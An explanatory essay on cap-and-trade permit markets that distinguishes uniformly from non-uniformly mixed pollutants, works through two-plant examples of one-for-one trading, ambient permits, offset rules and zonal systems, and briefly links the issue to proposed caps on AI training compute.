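# Uniformly and non-uniformly mixed pollutants in permit trading, and what the distinction means for compute

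## How permit markets work, and when location can be ignored

In emissions trading, or cap and trade, a government limits pollution by capping the total that a group of polluters may emit and dividing that cap into permits they can buy and sell. Each permit, called an allowance in the US Acid Rain Program, is the right to emit one unit of the pollutant, usually a ton. At the end of each period, every polluter must hold a permit for each unit it emitted. A firm that wants to emit more than its permits cover has to buy permits from a firm that emits less than its own permits cover, so trading doesn't change the total.

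Most such markets use one-for-one trading, in which a permit covers one ton of pollution no matter who emits it or where. This is harmless for uniformly mixed pollutants, which do the same damage wherever they are emitted, but not for non-uniformly mixed ones such as soot, which does more damage over a city than over the sea. The distinction therefore affects how freely a market can safely let permits be traded. It matters for computing power because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would cap the computation that developers use, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer), and let them trade permits for it. If the danger comes from a few very large training runs (a training run is one continuous use of computing power to produce or further train a model), a cap on total computation alone could fail to limit those runs.

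### What trading saves

Trading is worthwhile because cutting emissions costs some firms more than others. A source's marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting its emissions by one more unit. It usually rises as the source cuts deeper, since the firm takes the cheapest measures first.

Suppose two plants, A and B, each emit 100 tons a year. The government caps their combined emissions at 100 tons, so together they have to cut 100. A's marginal abatement cost is 1 dollar times the number of tons cut, so the tenth ton costs about 10 dollars and the fiftieth about 50. B's is 3 dollars times the number of tons cut. The total cost of a cut is the area under the plant's marginal cost line, so cutting q tons costs q²/2 dollars at A and 3q²/2 dollars at B.

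If the government orders equal cuts of 50 tons, A spends 1,250 dollars and B spends 3,750, or 5,000 in all. The last ton costs A 50 dollars and B 150, so if A cut one ton more and B one ton less, total emissions would be the same and the total cost would be about 100 dollars lower. Each further ton shifted from B to A saves a little less than the one before, until the two marginal costs are equal at 75 dollars, when A cuts 75 tons and B cuts 25. A then emits 25 tons and B emits 75. A spends 2,812.50 dollars and B spends 937.50, or 3,750 in all, a quarter less than under equal cuts.

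No official needs to know the plants' costs to get there. Suppose the government gives each plant 50 permits. As long as a permit fetches more than A's next ton of abatement costs, A gains by cutting further and selling. As long as a permit costs less than B's next ton, B gains by buying. The two stop at a price of 75 dollars, when B has bought 25 permits for 1,875 dollars. Counting that payment, A ends up 312.50 dollars better off than under equal cuts and B 937.50 better off. The way the government hands out the permits decides who pays whom, but in this simple model it does not affect who cuts. If B had received all 100 permits, A would have bought 25 of them and the plants would still have emitted 25 and 75 tons. (With two plants one has to assume that neither can push the price around, which is easier to believe of a market with several hundred firms.)

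The economist John Dales proposed such markets in 1968. He wanted property rights "not to air and water, but to the use of air and water", as Nives Dolšak quotes him in her chapter of Cole and Ostrom (2012), *Property in Land and Other Resources*. Montgomery (1972) formally proved in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* that a permit market reaches a given standard at the least total cost.

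Dales was reacting against the economic theory of his time, which recommended a tax on each polluter equal to its marginal damage, the harm done by one more unit of emissions from that source. Setting such a tax requires measuring that harm and putting a price on it. *Efficiency without Optimality* (Berta, 2020), a history of these ideas, describes how Dales and some of his contemporaries doubted that economists could do this. They left the acceptable level of pollution to politicians and looked only for the cheapest way of reaching it.

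That made the policy workable, but it also took damage out of the calculation. Tietenberg (1995), in *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters*, compares two kinds of policy. A fully efficient policy equates each source's marginal abatement cost with the marginal damage from that source, so the regulator must track where the pollution goes, whom it reaches and what it does to them. A policy with a target for total emissions only has to make marginal abatement costs equal across sources. It is far easier to run, but the regulator gives up control over where the emissions occur. The 3,750 dollars in the example include only abatement costs, so the figure would be the same whoever lived next to plant B.

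### Three conditions for one-for-one trading

After the trade B emits 25 tons more than it would have under equal cuts, and A emits 25 tons less. The saving of 1,250 dollars comes without added harm if three conditions hold:

1. A unit does the same harm whichever source emits it.
2. Harm depends only on the total, so splitting or pooling emissions changes nothing.
3. Nothing else harmful moves with the capped unit.

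Condition 1 would fail if, for example, B were upwind of a town and A upwind of open water, and a ton from B did four times the harm of a ton from A. The trade would cut 25 tons at A and add 25 tons at B, which would do as much harm as 100 tons from A, yet total recorded emissions would stay the same. According to Tietenberg, the harm done by a ton depends on the source's location, the local weather, the height of the smokestack and the sensitivity of the land where the pollutant comes down. Economists who model these markets represent the physical part of this difference with a transfer coefficient, which is the rise in concentration at a given place caused by one unit of emissions from a given source.

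Condition 2 can fail even when the plants are exactly alike. Suppose A and B are in two towns of the same size with the same weather, and the harm in each town rises with the square of local emissions, as it might if people can tolerate a little smoke but fall ill from a lot. Equal cuts leave 50 tons in each town, causing 50² + 50² = 5,000 units of harm. Trading leaves 25 tons in one and 75 in the other, causing 25² + 75² = 6,250 units, a quarter more harm from the same 100 tons. Pooling emissions over time can matter in the same way, because a plant that releases its yearly tonnage in one month is more likely to push the air past a limit than a plant that spreads it over twelve.

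Condition 2 implies condition 1, because a harm that depends only on the total cannot depend on the source. The two are still worth separating because they call for different remedies when they fail. A regulator could deal with the upwind plant by requiring it to hold more permits per ton. That would not help the two identical towns, where there is no reason to require more permits per ton from one plant than the other, and the problem is the concentration of emissions in one place.

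Condition 3 concerns everything the permit does not cover. A plant that burns coal emits carbon dioxide, sulfur dioxide and fine particles together. If the permit covers only one of them, a plant that buys permits to keep burning coal also keeps emitting the other two. A pollutant released together with the capped one is called a co-pollutant, and it can do local harm even where the capped pollutant does none.

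### Mixing, accumulation and hot spots

A uniformly mixed pollutant is one that meets conditions 1 and 2, so its harm depends on total emissions and not on their source. A non-uniformly mixed pollutant is one whose harm depends on where it is emitted, so it fails condition 1 and often condition 2. Neither definition includes condition 3, so one-for-one trading in a uniformly mixed pollutant can still shift harm from one neighbourhood to another.

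A pollutant is uniformly mixed if the harm it does does not depend on where it is emitted, even if some people suffer more than others. The chemicals that thin the ozone layer are an example. Dolšak explains in the Cole and Ostrom volume that the thinning is worst at high latitudes and slight in the tropics, but that it makes no difference where on earth a factory or a leaking refrigerator releases a ton. Some of these chemicals destroy more ozone per ton than others, so adding them up requires multiplying the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential. Condition 1 holds for weighted tons but not for raw tons, so whether a market meets the conditions depends partly on the unit the regulator picks.

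Textbooks also distinguish pollutants that accumulate in the environment from those that disperse or break down about as fast as they arrive. This distinction is easy to confuse with mixing. The University of San Diego lecture notes *Economics 308* give the pesticide DDT as an example of a pollutant that accumulates. Carbon dioxide accumulates and mixes uniformly, while sulfur dioxide does neither. A toxic chemical in the mud of one harbour accumulates but stays where it is. Accumulation affects how large the cap should be and whether firms may save permits for later years. A regulator can respond to it by tightening the cap, but that does not determine which of two plants emits the remaining tons.

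When location matters and a market ignores it, the main risk is a hot spot. In Tietenberg's strict sense, a hot spot is a place where the concentration of pollution is unacceptably high. In a looser sense, it is a place where pollution is higher than it would have been without trading. The town around plant B is a hot spot in the looser sense, since the plant emits 75 tons and equal cuts would have left 50. It is also one in the strict sense if the town's air reaches the legal limit when the plant emits 60 tons, but not if the air stays within the limit up to 80 tons. In either case, the air is cleaner than before the program, when B emitted 100 tons. A claim that trading did or did not create hot spots therefore means little unless the reader knows what level of pollution the writer is using for comparison.

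Strict hot spots are a practical concern. Ordinary emission permits count units emitted, regardless of where the emissions end up. Tietenberg reports earlier work with Scott Atkinson in which trading these permits could breach air-quality standards in a setting where conventional regulation was sure to meet them.

### Carbon dioxide, sulfur dioxide and lead

Carbon dioxide passes the test on mixing. It builds up in the atmosphere and traps heat there, and Keohane and Olmstead (2016), in *Markets and the Environment*, describe cutting it as a global public good because every country benefits, whichever one makes the cut. A trade of carbon dioxide permits between A and B therefore does not affect the climate. Carbon dioxide does not clearly meet condition 3, however. Keohane and Olmstead note that moving away from fossil fuels also reduces sulfur dioxide and particles in the local air, which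 they count as a benefit of climate policy. By the same reasoning, people living near a plant that buys permits and keeps burning fossil fuels miss out on that benefit.

Sulfur dioxide fails condition 1 outright, but the United States chose to trade it one for one across the whole country. According to Tietenberg, this was because modelling before the program began showed that unrestricted trading would produce cuts in the same areas that a more elaborate system would have targeted, so the elaborate system seemed to require a lot of extra administration for little gain. Santiago, Chile, traded permits for particles without regard to location because the required cuts were so large that any shift caused by trading would be small by comparison.

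Both arguments may be good ones, but they are weaker than the argument for carbon dioxide because they depend on where abatement happened to be cheap, or on how deep the cut was, and not on any property of the pollutant. Tietenberg points out that when plants open, close or move, nothing in the design of a plain emission permit stops concentrations from rising past the target.

Lead in gasoline is harder to classify. American refiners began adding lead compounds in the 1920s because they were a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. Lead from the exhaust harmed children's mental development and raised adults' blood pressure. It mixed very poorly in the air. Dolšak notes that lead does not travel far, and that concentrations were highest beside highways and fell steeply with distance. If only its behavior in the air mattered, it would not make sense to trade lead one for one.

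The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless let refineries trade lead rights. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, call the program the first large-scale use of tradable permits for an environmental purpose. The 1982 rules limited refineries to a quarterly average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, with a short reprieve for very small ones. Refineries could meet the limit jointly, so one below it could sell the difference to one above it. The EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 grams during 1985 and to 0.1 in 1986. From 1985 refiners could also bank unused rights for use until the end of 1987.

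Unlike the market of plants A and B, the scheme had no fixed total. A refinery's lead rights equalled its output of leaded gasoline times the standard, so the sum of all rights rose and fell with production. The EPA did not foresee that this rule would also let service stations earn rights to sell by mixing alcohol into leaded gasoline, which lowered the lead per gallon. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the beginning of 1985, and twice as many within a year. Their reports contained so many errors that enforcement slowed badly.

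Refiners still traded about 7 percent of all lead rights in the third quarter of 1983 and over half in the second quarter of 1987, mostly from large refineries with low abatement costs to small ones with high costs. Newell and Rogers put the savings at hundreds of millions of dollars, but this estimate is rough because the EPA never collected full price data and they had to rely on anecdotal prices. The rules on refineries account for about 36 percent of the reduction in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988. Demand for leaded gasoline would have shrunk anyway as older cars were scrapped, because cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel.

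Lead from gasoline settles beside the road, but it was still safe to trade for two reasons. First, the traders were refineries and the emitters were cars, and there was little relation between where a refinery stood and where motorists burned its gasoline. Second, Tietenberg explains, gasoline from different producers mixed in the distribution system, which averaged out the differences that trading had introduced among refiners. If A and B had been refineries feeding one pipeline, drivers downstream would have bought the same blend with or without the trade. Children who lived by a highway still breathed more lead than other children, but trades between refineries did not change that.

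So the lead was mixed before vehicles emitted it. It met conditions 1 and 2 at the refinery gate, where the EPA counted it, but not at the tailpipe. If the EPA had issued the permits to bus companies instead, a company that bought more could have raised the lead in the air along its own routes. Condition 3 held for a similar reason. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so a driver who put leaded fuel in a newer car also increased its emissions of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. But where this extra harm occurred depended on where the blended gasoline went, not on who held the permits.

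The one gap in the case is that some region might have bought most of its gasoline from small refineries that kept the lead content high by buying rights. Newell and Rogers reply that a uniform standard would quite possibly have exempted small refineries, as earlier rules had. Their reply answers the objection about hot spots in the looser sense, because the region might have fared no better without trading. But ruling out a hot spot in the strict sense would require measuring the lead in that region's air.

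## Ambient permits and pollution offsets

Pipelines blended leaded gasoline before it was burned, but soot and sulfur dioxide aren't blended before they reach people downwind, so a market in these pollutants has to deal with location in another way. One early proposal was to limit the concentration of pollution in particular places, instead of the total tonnage, and let firms trade within those limits. In theory this meets every limit at the lowest cost. But it is complicated to run, and economists have worked hard to find a simpler system that still protects each place.

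### Least cost with a standard at each receptor

In *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983) use Montgomery's formulation of the problem. A region has m sources of pollution at fixed sites and n receptors, which are places where the regulator limits the concentration of the pollutant. The regulator can choose receptors from a map of modelled concentrations, for instance where the air is worst, so a receptor need not have a measuring instrument. The regulator can also set a stricter limit where more people live.

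Each pair of a source i and a receptor j has its own transfer coefficient dᵢⱼ (the rise at j per unit emitted at i). Even the width of the smokestack and the temperature and speed of the gas leaving it affect the coefficient. The coefficients form a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each receptor. To get the reading at a receptor, one multiplies each source's emissions by its coefficient there and adds up the results. If cᵢ(eᵢ) is what it costs source i to hold its emissions down to eᵢ, and qⱼ is the standard at receptor j, the problem is to

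minimize c₁(e₁) + c₂(e₂) + … + cₘ(eₘ)

subject to d₁ⱼe₁ + d₂ⱼe₂ + … + dₘⱼeₘ ≤ qⱼ at every receptor j,

with no source's emissions below zero.

Suppose the only receptor for plants A and B is in a city. A ton from A adds 0.2 units to the city's reading, a ton from B adds 0.8, and the standard is 50. Equal cuts leave each plant emitting 50 tons, so the reading is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 50, which just meets the standard. One-for-one trading moves 25 tons of emissions from A to B, and the reading rises to 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 75 = 65.

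The cheapest way to keep the city's reading at 50 depends on what each plant pays per unit taken off the reading, not per ton cut. If both plants cut equally, A's last ton of abatement costs 50 dollars and lowers the reading by 0.2 units, or 250 dollars per unit. B's last ton costs 150 dollars but lowers the reading by 0.8 units, or 187.50 dollars per unit. B should therefore cut more than A, even though it pays three times as much per ton. At the cheapest split, A cuts 39.5 tons and B cuts 52.6, and each pays about 197 dollars for the last unit it takes off the reading. A then emits 60.5 tons and B emits 47.4, at a total cost of about 4,934 dollars.

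That is only 66 dollars less than equal cuts would cost, whereas one-for-one trading saved 1,250 dollars. In this example, nearly all of that larger saving came from letting the city's air get worse. Total emissions rise from 100 to 107.9 tons at the least-cost point, because most of A's emissions miss the city.

Uniform mixing is the special case in which all sources have the same coefficients. If a ton from either plant added 0.5 units, the city's reading would always be half of total emissions, so a standard of 50 would amount to a cap of 100 tons. The one-for-one market, with its total cost of 3,750 dollars, would then be the cheapest solution. More generally, if all sources have the same coefficient at a receptor, the standard there is a cap on total emissions. If this is true at every receptor, the regulator only has to enforce the tightest cap.

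### Ambient permits

Montgomery analysed two kinds of tradable license. Economists now call one of them, his "pollution license", an ambient permit. It is the right to raise the concentration at one receptor by one unit. The regulator issues as many permits for each receptor as the standard there allows, and each source must hold enough to cover its emissions multiplied by its coefficient at that receptor.

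For the city, the regulator issues 50 permits. Suppose it gives 10 to A and 40 to B, which lets each emit 50 tons. Because a ton uses up 0.2 permits at A and 0.8 at B, both plants can profit from trading, and the price settles at about 197 dollars per permit. A buys 2.1 permits from B for about 416 dollars, whereas in the one-for-one market B was the buyer. A then emits 10.5 tons more and B emits 2.6 tons less, a ratio of four to one. After the payment, A is about 55 dollars better off than under equal cuts, and B is about 10 dollars better off.

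Montgomery proved that a permit market reaches least cost for any number of receptors and any initial allocation of ambient permits, provided every source minimizes its costs and none can influence prices. If B had received all 50 permits, it would have sold 12.1 to A for about 2,389 dollars, and the plants would still have emitted 60.5 and 47.4 tons. A regulator can therefore use the initial allocation to win over the firms or districts whose support it needs, without making the policy more expensive.

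As in the one-for-one market, the regulator doesn't need to know the firms' costs, but it needs the standards, the coefficients and a record of what each source emits. The coefficients are hard to get because they can only come from a model of how the pollutant spreads, and if they are wrong, the market will protect the wrong places. They can also change when a plant installs new equipment, since a scrubber may alter the gas leaving the stack as well as the amount of pollution in it.

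Firms have a harder time, because they need separate permits for each receptor they affect. Suppose there is a second receptor, in a village near A, where a ton from A adds 0.5 units, a ton from B adds 0.1, and the standard is 40. At the least-cost point, the village's reading is 0.5 × 60.5 + 0.1 × 47.4, or about 35, which is within the standard, so the least-cost emissions stay the same. But A now needs 12.1 city permits and 30.3 village permits, and B needs 37.9 city permits and 4.7 village permits. With a hundred receptors, each plant would need up to a hundred kinds of permit, each with its own price.

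### Emission licenses and the rule against raising any reading

Under Montgomery's other design, firms don't need a portfolio of permits. Each firm holds what he called emission licenses, which are counted in units of emissions, and may buy more from any other firm. The exchange rate between the two firms must ensure that no trade raises pollution at any receptor. This requirement, which Krupnick and colleagues call a nondegradation condition, can keep the market from reaching least cost.

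With equal cuts, the city's reading is 50, which is its standard, and the village's is 0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 30, below its standard of 40. To reach the least-cost point, A has to buy licenses from B and emit more. If A buys a license for one ton from B, A could emit four more tons without raising the city's reading, but only 0.2 more tons without raising the village's, because B's ton contributed 0.1 units there and each of A's tons contributes 0.5. A therefore gets 0.2 tons, worth about 10 dollars in avoided abatement, for a license whose loss costs B about 150 dollars. Trading the other way doesn't pay either, because a license bought from A lets B emit a quarter of a ton more, worth about 37.50 dollars, and costs A 50. No trade takes place, and the plants' combined abatement cost stays at 5,000 dollars. The rule has prevented the village's reading from rising from 30 to 35, even though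 the village's standard would have allowed it.

A regulator could avoid this by choosing the right starting allocation. If it gave A licenses for 71.1 tons and B licenses for 44.7, both receptors would start exactly at their standards, and B would buy from A until the plants reached least cost. This works with two plants and two receptors because two equations in two unknowns usually have a solution. But Krupnick and colleagues point out that with a third receptor, generally no pair of emission levels would put all three exactly at their standards. The regulator would then have to calculate the least-cost emissions before choosing the starting allocation. To do that it would need to know the firms' costs, in which case it could simply tell each firm how much to emit.

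Even with a good initial allocation of licenses, firms may be unable to trade their way to the cheapest solution. McGartland and Oates (1985), in *Marketable Permits for the Prevention of Environmental Deterioration*, found an error in Montgomery's proof that firms could always get the licenses they needed. Their counterexample amounts to three plants in a row, with a receptor in each of the two gaps. The outer plants each affect one receptor, and the middle plant affects both. Each plant has ten licenses, and both receptors start exactly at their standards. The cheapest solution is for the middle plant to shut down and each outer plant to double its emissions, which would leave pollution at both receptors unchanged. But each outer plant would need all ten of the middle plant's licenses. Firms cannot split a license, which carries the right to pollute at every receptor its first owner affected.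 An outer plant that buys one from the middle plant therefore also gets a right at the far receptor, which it cannot use and the other outer plant needs.

### Three rules for offsets

Krupnick and colleagues proposed dropping the rule against raising readings. Under their pollution offset system, firms trade emission permits at any ratio, as long as no receptor exceeds its standard. To approve a trade, the regulator enters the new emissions into its air-quality model and checks the predicted readings. B could then cut 2.6 tons and A could emit 10.5 tons more, a trade that emission licenses blocked. The city's reading would stay at 50 and the village's would rise to 35, so the regulator would approve the trade. In the example of three plants in a row, the middle plant could make one deal with both neighbours.

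They showed that the least-cost allocation is the only one at which no profitable trade remains, whatever the starting point. This result is weaker than Montgomery's theorem for ambient permits, which shows that a set of prices exists at which the market settles at least cost. Their result doesn't guarantee that firms will find the profitable trades, and they were careful to call it a "trading equilibrium" rather than a market equilibrium.

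Another objection is that the pollution offset lets air get dirtier wherever it is cleaner than the law requires, as in the village. McGartland and Oates call it a myth that pollution does no damage until it reaches the standard, since for most pollutants a little more pollution does a little more damage. Their modified offset sets each limit at the standard or the reading before trading began, whichever is lower, so the village's limit would be 30 instead of 40. This is less strict than Montgomery's rule, which applies afresh to every trade, because later trades may still raise a reading that earlier trades have lowered.

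Atkinson and Tietenberg suggested another rule, the nondegradation offset. As Tietenberg describes it, firms may trade as long as pollution does not exceed the standard at any receptor and total emissions do not rise. Despite its name, this rule differs from Montgomery's condition. The limit on total emissions gives some protection to places outside the region, where the regulator has no receptors.

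| Rule | What a trade may not do | Result for A and B, starting from 50 tons each |
|---|---|---|
| Emission licenses | Raise the reading at any receptor | No profitable trade; 5,000 dollars |
| Pollution offset | Push a receptor over its standard | A emits 60.5 tons and B 47.4; 4,934 dollars |
| Modified offset | Push a receptor over its standard or its reading before trading began, whichever is lower | No profitable trade; 5,000 dollars |
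| Nondegradation offset | Push a receptor over its standard, or raise total emissions | No profitable trade; 5,000 dollars |

The nondegradation offset blocks the trade because reaching the least-cost point requires total emissions of 107.9 tons. If total emissions are not allowed to rise, B has to cut a full ton for each extra ton A emits, which costs B 150 dollars and saves A only 50.

Having only two plants probably makes the stricter rules look worse than they are, because a blocked trade has no substitute. McGartland and Oates concede that their modified offset starts with every receptor at its limit, so the first trades are as constrained as under Montgomery's rule. They expect this to matter little in a real city, where a buyer has many possible sellers and can combine purchases from two of them. After a few trades, most receptors would have room again. In their simulation of Baltimore,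 only three or four receptors were still at their limits after all the profitable trades.

### Simulations of Baltimore and St. Louis

The Baltimore model covered particles from more than 400 sources. McGartland and Oates compared the existing regulations, under which officials set requirements for each source, with the cheapest outcomes under two of the offset rules. They first capped pollution at every receptor at 98 micrograms per cubic meter, the existing level at the most polluted receptor. The existing regulations cost 112.9 million dollars a year in 1980 prices, the modified offset 46.3 million and the pollution offset 27.1 million. The modified offset therefore achieved more than three quarters of the pollution offset's saving without making the air worse at any receptor.

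Under the pollution offset, emissions more than doubled, from 23,358 tons a year to 49,392, and the concentration at some receptors rose by as much as 10 micrograms. Part of the extra saving came from less abatement in districts with relatively clean air. The modified offset raised emissions by only 4 percent and improved the air at most receptors. Both were possible because wind carries much of what some plants emit out over Chesapeake Bay and the Atlantic, where there were no receptors.

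The cost gap between the rules narrowed under a tighter standard of 85 micrograms, the level required to meet the federal standard. The modified offset then cost 76.6 million dollars and the pollution offset 61.4 million. Even distant suburban plants had to cut their emissions to clean up the city center that much. Those cuts also improved the suburbs' air and left little spare capacity to use up. Both rules still cost far less than the existing regulations, which had not met the standard.

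Tietenberg reports that he and Atkinson compared all three offset rules in a study of St. Louis, again for particles. The nondegradation offset cost only slightly more than ambient permits when the target was the main federal standard, and under 10 percent more for two of the three starting allocations they tried. The modified offset cost more and also led to higher emissions. All three rules were much cheaper than the regulations they would have replaced.

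These studies are fairly good evidence that a regulator can protect particular places and still save money, but they don't show which of the stricter rules is better. McGartland and Oates left the nondegradation offset out of their study, and the ranking from St. Louis may not hold in cities with different winds and plant locations. The choice also depends on what a regulator wants to protect. The modified offset protects clean districts inside the region, but its designers admit that it could effectively ban development in a place with no pollution. The nondegradation offset allows some deterioration there and limits the pollution that leaves the region.

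A more serious limitation is that these simulations include no trading. A computer finds the cheapest set of emissions that a rule allows, and the researchers record its cost. Tietenberg warns that real trades under the pollution offset and the modified offset are unlikely to save as much as the maximum in the simulations.

### Obstacles to running such a market

Ambient permits require a separate market for each receptor, so adding receptors to map pollution more precisely can also add trades. In Krupnick and colleagues' static model, ten firms that need to change their emissions form 45 possible pairs, so a pollution offset system would need at most 45 two-party trades. With nine receptors, ambient permits could require up to 405. A firm might have to sell permits for one receptor while buying them for another. Equipment that controls two pollutants at once adds another complication, because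 whether it is worth buying depends on permit prices in both sets of markets.

Those prices may also be hard to predict. Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982), in *The Empirical Properties of Two Classes of Designs for Transferable Discharge Permit*, simulated ambient permits for the 27 largest sources of particles in St. Louis, with nine receptors. At five of the receptors, permits were worth nothing under any of the six standards they tried, because the cuts firms made to meet the standard elsewhere also met it there. At another, the price was 100 dollars under a fairly loose standard. As the standard tightened, the price fell to zero, rose to 653 and then 2,606 dollars, and returned to zero under the strictest standard, because meeting that standard at a different receptor required cuts deep enough to meet it at all the others. A firm deciding whether to build a scrubber that will last for decades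 would struggle to plan around such prices.

But since so few receptors mattered, Atkinson and Tietenberg found that a market for only the most polluted one had a total cost very close to that of the full system. With this simpler market, though, the regulator no longer controls pollution at the other receptors.

Splitting a market by location also leaves fewer traders in each part. Montgomery opened his 1972 paper with an extreme case that Kenneth Arrow had described. If every combination of a polluter and a victim is a separate commodity, each market has one buyer and one seller, and nothing forces them toward a competitive price. A market for each receptor is less extreme, since every source that affects the place takes part in it, but the market for a receptor beside two large plants may still have only two significant traders. The theorem that the starting allocation doesn't matter assumes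 that no firm can influence the price. Hahn (1981), in *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits*, modeled a market in which some firms can, and showed that the starting allocation then affects the outcome.

Another problem with receptors is that pollution can move to places between them. A regulator can add receptors, but under ambient permits each new one needs its own market, and moving an existing one disrupts the holdings of everyone who bought permits for it. Offsets are more flexible because the regulator can use its model to search for the most polluted air anywhere in the region each time firms propose a trade, without creating new permits for them to buy.

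Offsets have their own weakness, which is that the order of trades matters. Suppose that before A and B trade, a new plant C opens near the village, where each of its tons adds one unit, and that C does not affect the city. C can emit 10 tons without buying offsets, because the village has room for 10 more units. A and B then cannot make their trade unless C cuts 5 tons. If C was built without filters, adding them may well cost more than the 66 dollars the trade would save. Had A and B traded first, the village would have had room for only 5 tons from C, and C could have been designed with filters. Tietenberg describes research in which early trades ruled out later, cheaper ones in this way, and notes that the equilibrium Krupnick and colleagues identified is unlikely to last in a normal permit market.

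Nobody owns the spare room for pollution at a receptor, which also invites free riding. If firm A pays firm B to cut emissions, the air improves at every receptor that B affects, including some that A does not. Another firm can then use that room to expand without paying. McGartland and Oates acknowledge that free riding could keep a market from reaching the least-cost outcome, particularly when the best deal involves several firms.

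### What regulators used instead

Hahn thought the chance of a regulator setting up several markets for one pollutant in the same airshed was "next to nil". For air pollution, the record up to the mid-1990s supports his view. None of the programs in Tietenberg's 1995 survey used ambient permits. The markets for sulfur dioxide, lead and Santiago's particles ignored location, and regulators who worried about location restricted trades in other ways.

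Nobody tried ambient permits, so this doesn't show that they would have failed. The usual explanation for why they weren't tried is complexity, but in some places the gain would also have been small. Hahn estimated that using several receptor markets for sulfur oxides in Los Angeles instead of one market would have saved little on abatement, which is consistent with the St. Louis result for a single receptor.

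The offset rules came closer to adoption. Under its Emissions Trading policy, the EPA let existing plants exchange emissions of the same pollutant, and it required new sources in areas that violated the standards to obtain cuts from existing ones. Krupnick and colleagues thought the policy closely resembled their proposal, and Maryland was then considering a version that would have applied their proposal almost exactly. The federal policy was stricter than the pollution offset because it allowed exchanges between existing plants only if they did not make air pollution worse, which is closer to Montgomery's rule. According to Atkinson and Tietenberg, court rulings on the Clean Air Act also suggested that a strategy could not allow total emissions to rise, even if it met every air-quality standard. The trade between A and B would probably have violated both restrictions.

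The cost of checking trades also deterred firms from trading. Firms that were far apart normally had to show that their trade would not harm air quality, and Tietenberg notes that the modelling this required could cost more than the trade would save. Firms next door to each other were exempt from this requirement, and many of the trades that took place were between neighbouring sources or within a single plant.

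## Zones, trading ratios and damage-weighted permits

In the two-plant example, a regulator can keep the city's air within its standard and still allow one-for-one trading by issuing fewer permits, but this is expensive. Because A can cut emissions cheaply, it makes most of the cuts as the cap tightens, even though a ton from A adds only 0.2 units to the city's reading and a ton from B adds 0.8. The reading doesn't fall to 50 until A emits nothing and B emits 62.5 tons. The total cost is about $7,109, compared with $5,000 for equal cuts and $4,934 for the cheapest way of meeting the standard.

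Trading still makes a given total cut cheaper. The plants cut 137.5 tons between them, and if each had cut half of that, they would have spent 9,453 dollars, 2,344 more than they did with trading. But equal cuts meet the standard with only 100 tons of abatement. Cutting another 37.5 tons adds 4,453 dollars, more than trading saves.

The penalty for ignoring location depends on where each plant is. If A and B swapped places, most of the city's pollution would come from the plant with cheap abatement. One-for-one trading would then meet the standard for 2,219 dollars and the cheapest solution would cost 1,913 dollars, so the penalty would be 16 percent instead of 44 percent.

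### The penalty in simulations

The range is much wider in simulations of real regions. Tietenberg collected eight studies that compared emission permits with the least-cost solution and conventional regulation when all three met similar limits on concentration.

| Region and pollutant | Cost of emission permits ÷ least cost | Cost of regulation ÷ cost of emission permits |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, sulfates | 1.07 | 1.05 |
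| Cuyahoga County, Ohio, sulfur dioxide, local and long-range standards | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| St. Louis, particles, looser standard | 1.67 | 6.00 |
| Baltimore, particles | 1.88 | 2.50 |
| Cuyahoga County, sulfur dioxide, local standards only | 1.91 | 0.78 |
| Lower Delaware Valley, particles | 1.97 | 11.10 |
| Lower Delaware Valley, sulfur dioxide | 2.13 | 0.83 |
| Four Corners, sulfur dioxide | 2.50 | 1.70 |
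| St. Louis, particles, stricter standard | 4.51 | 1.33 |
| Baltimore, nitrogen dioxide | 8.64 | 0.69 |
| Chicago, nitrogen dioxide | 33.9 | 0.42 |

Tietenberg attributes this to the layout of the sources. If a few large ones cluster around the most polluted receptor, they have to cut emissions very deeply, and their last tons are expensive to remove. One-for-one trading sets the same permit price for every source in the region, so distant plants also cut until their last ton costs that much, even though little of their pollution reaches the receptor. Less of this abatement is wasted if the sources are more spread out and no cluster dominates the worst receptor.

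Within a city, the extra cost of emission permits also varies with the pollutant and the standard. In Baltimore, emission permits cost less than twice the minimum for particles but more than eight times the minimum for nitrogen dioxide. In St. Louis, tightening the limit on particles from 60 to 40 micrograms per cubic meter raised the ratio of permit cost to minimum cost from 1.67 to 4.51. In Cuyahoga County, the ratio fell when the researchers added standards for pollution that travels long distances, because a ton that misses the local receptors may still do harm farther away.

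Emission permits can also cost more than the regulations they replace. In the Chicago study, they cost about 2.4 times as much as the proposed regulations. Wherever emission permits cost more, they also required larger total cuts. However, the simulations leave out innovation, and Tietenberg thinks the incentive to find cheaper ways of cutting pollution may be trading's most important long-run effect.

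On the other hand, the simulations assume that the regulator knows exactly how many permits to issue, which would require knowing every firm's costs. In their St. Louis study, Atkinson and Tietenberg tried a rule that many states used when planning how to meet air standards. The rule cut the region's total emissions by the same percentage that pollution had to fall at the worst receptor. Under this rule, one-for-one trading left 4.44 micrograms from the plants in the model at the worst receptor when the target was 2, and 10.04 when the target was 10. A regulator who could not predict the size of the error would have to issue fewer permits to be safe, which would make the policy more expensive than in the table.

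### Dividing a region into zones

A zonal permit system divides a region into zones, caps emissions in each, and bars or restricts trades between them. Plants near the worst receptor can then face a tighter cap than plants farther away. If A and B were in separate zones with caps of 60.5 and 47.4 tons, they would meet the city's standard at the lowest cost.

But the regulator has to choose those caps, and finding the best ones requires knowing each source's costs and transfer coefficients. Caps of 90 tons for A's zone and 40 for B's would also keep the city's reading at 50, but would cost 5,450 dollars, more than equal cuts would. The plants couldn't correct the mistake by trading, because the zone boundary lies between them.

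Tietenberg reports on simulations of three rules for setting zone caps without cost data. Two cut every zone's emissions by the same percentage, starting from either uncontrolled or currently allowed emissions. The third based each zone's cut on how much the air had to improve at a receptor inside it. All three rules cost far more than the minimum, and none was clearly the best. Even perfect caps would go out of date as plants opened and closed.

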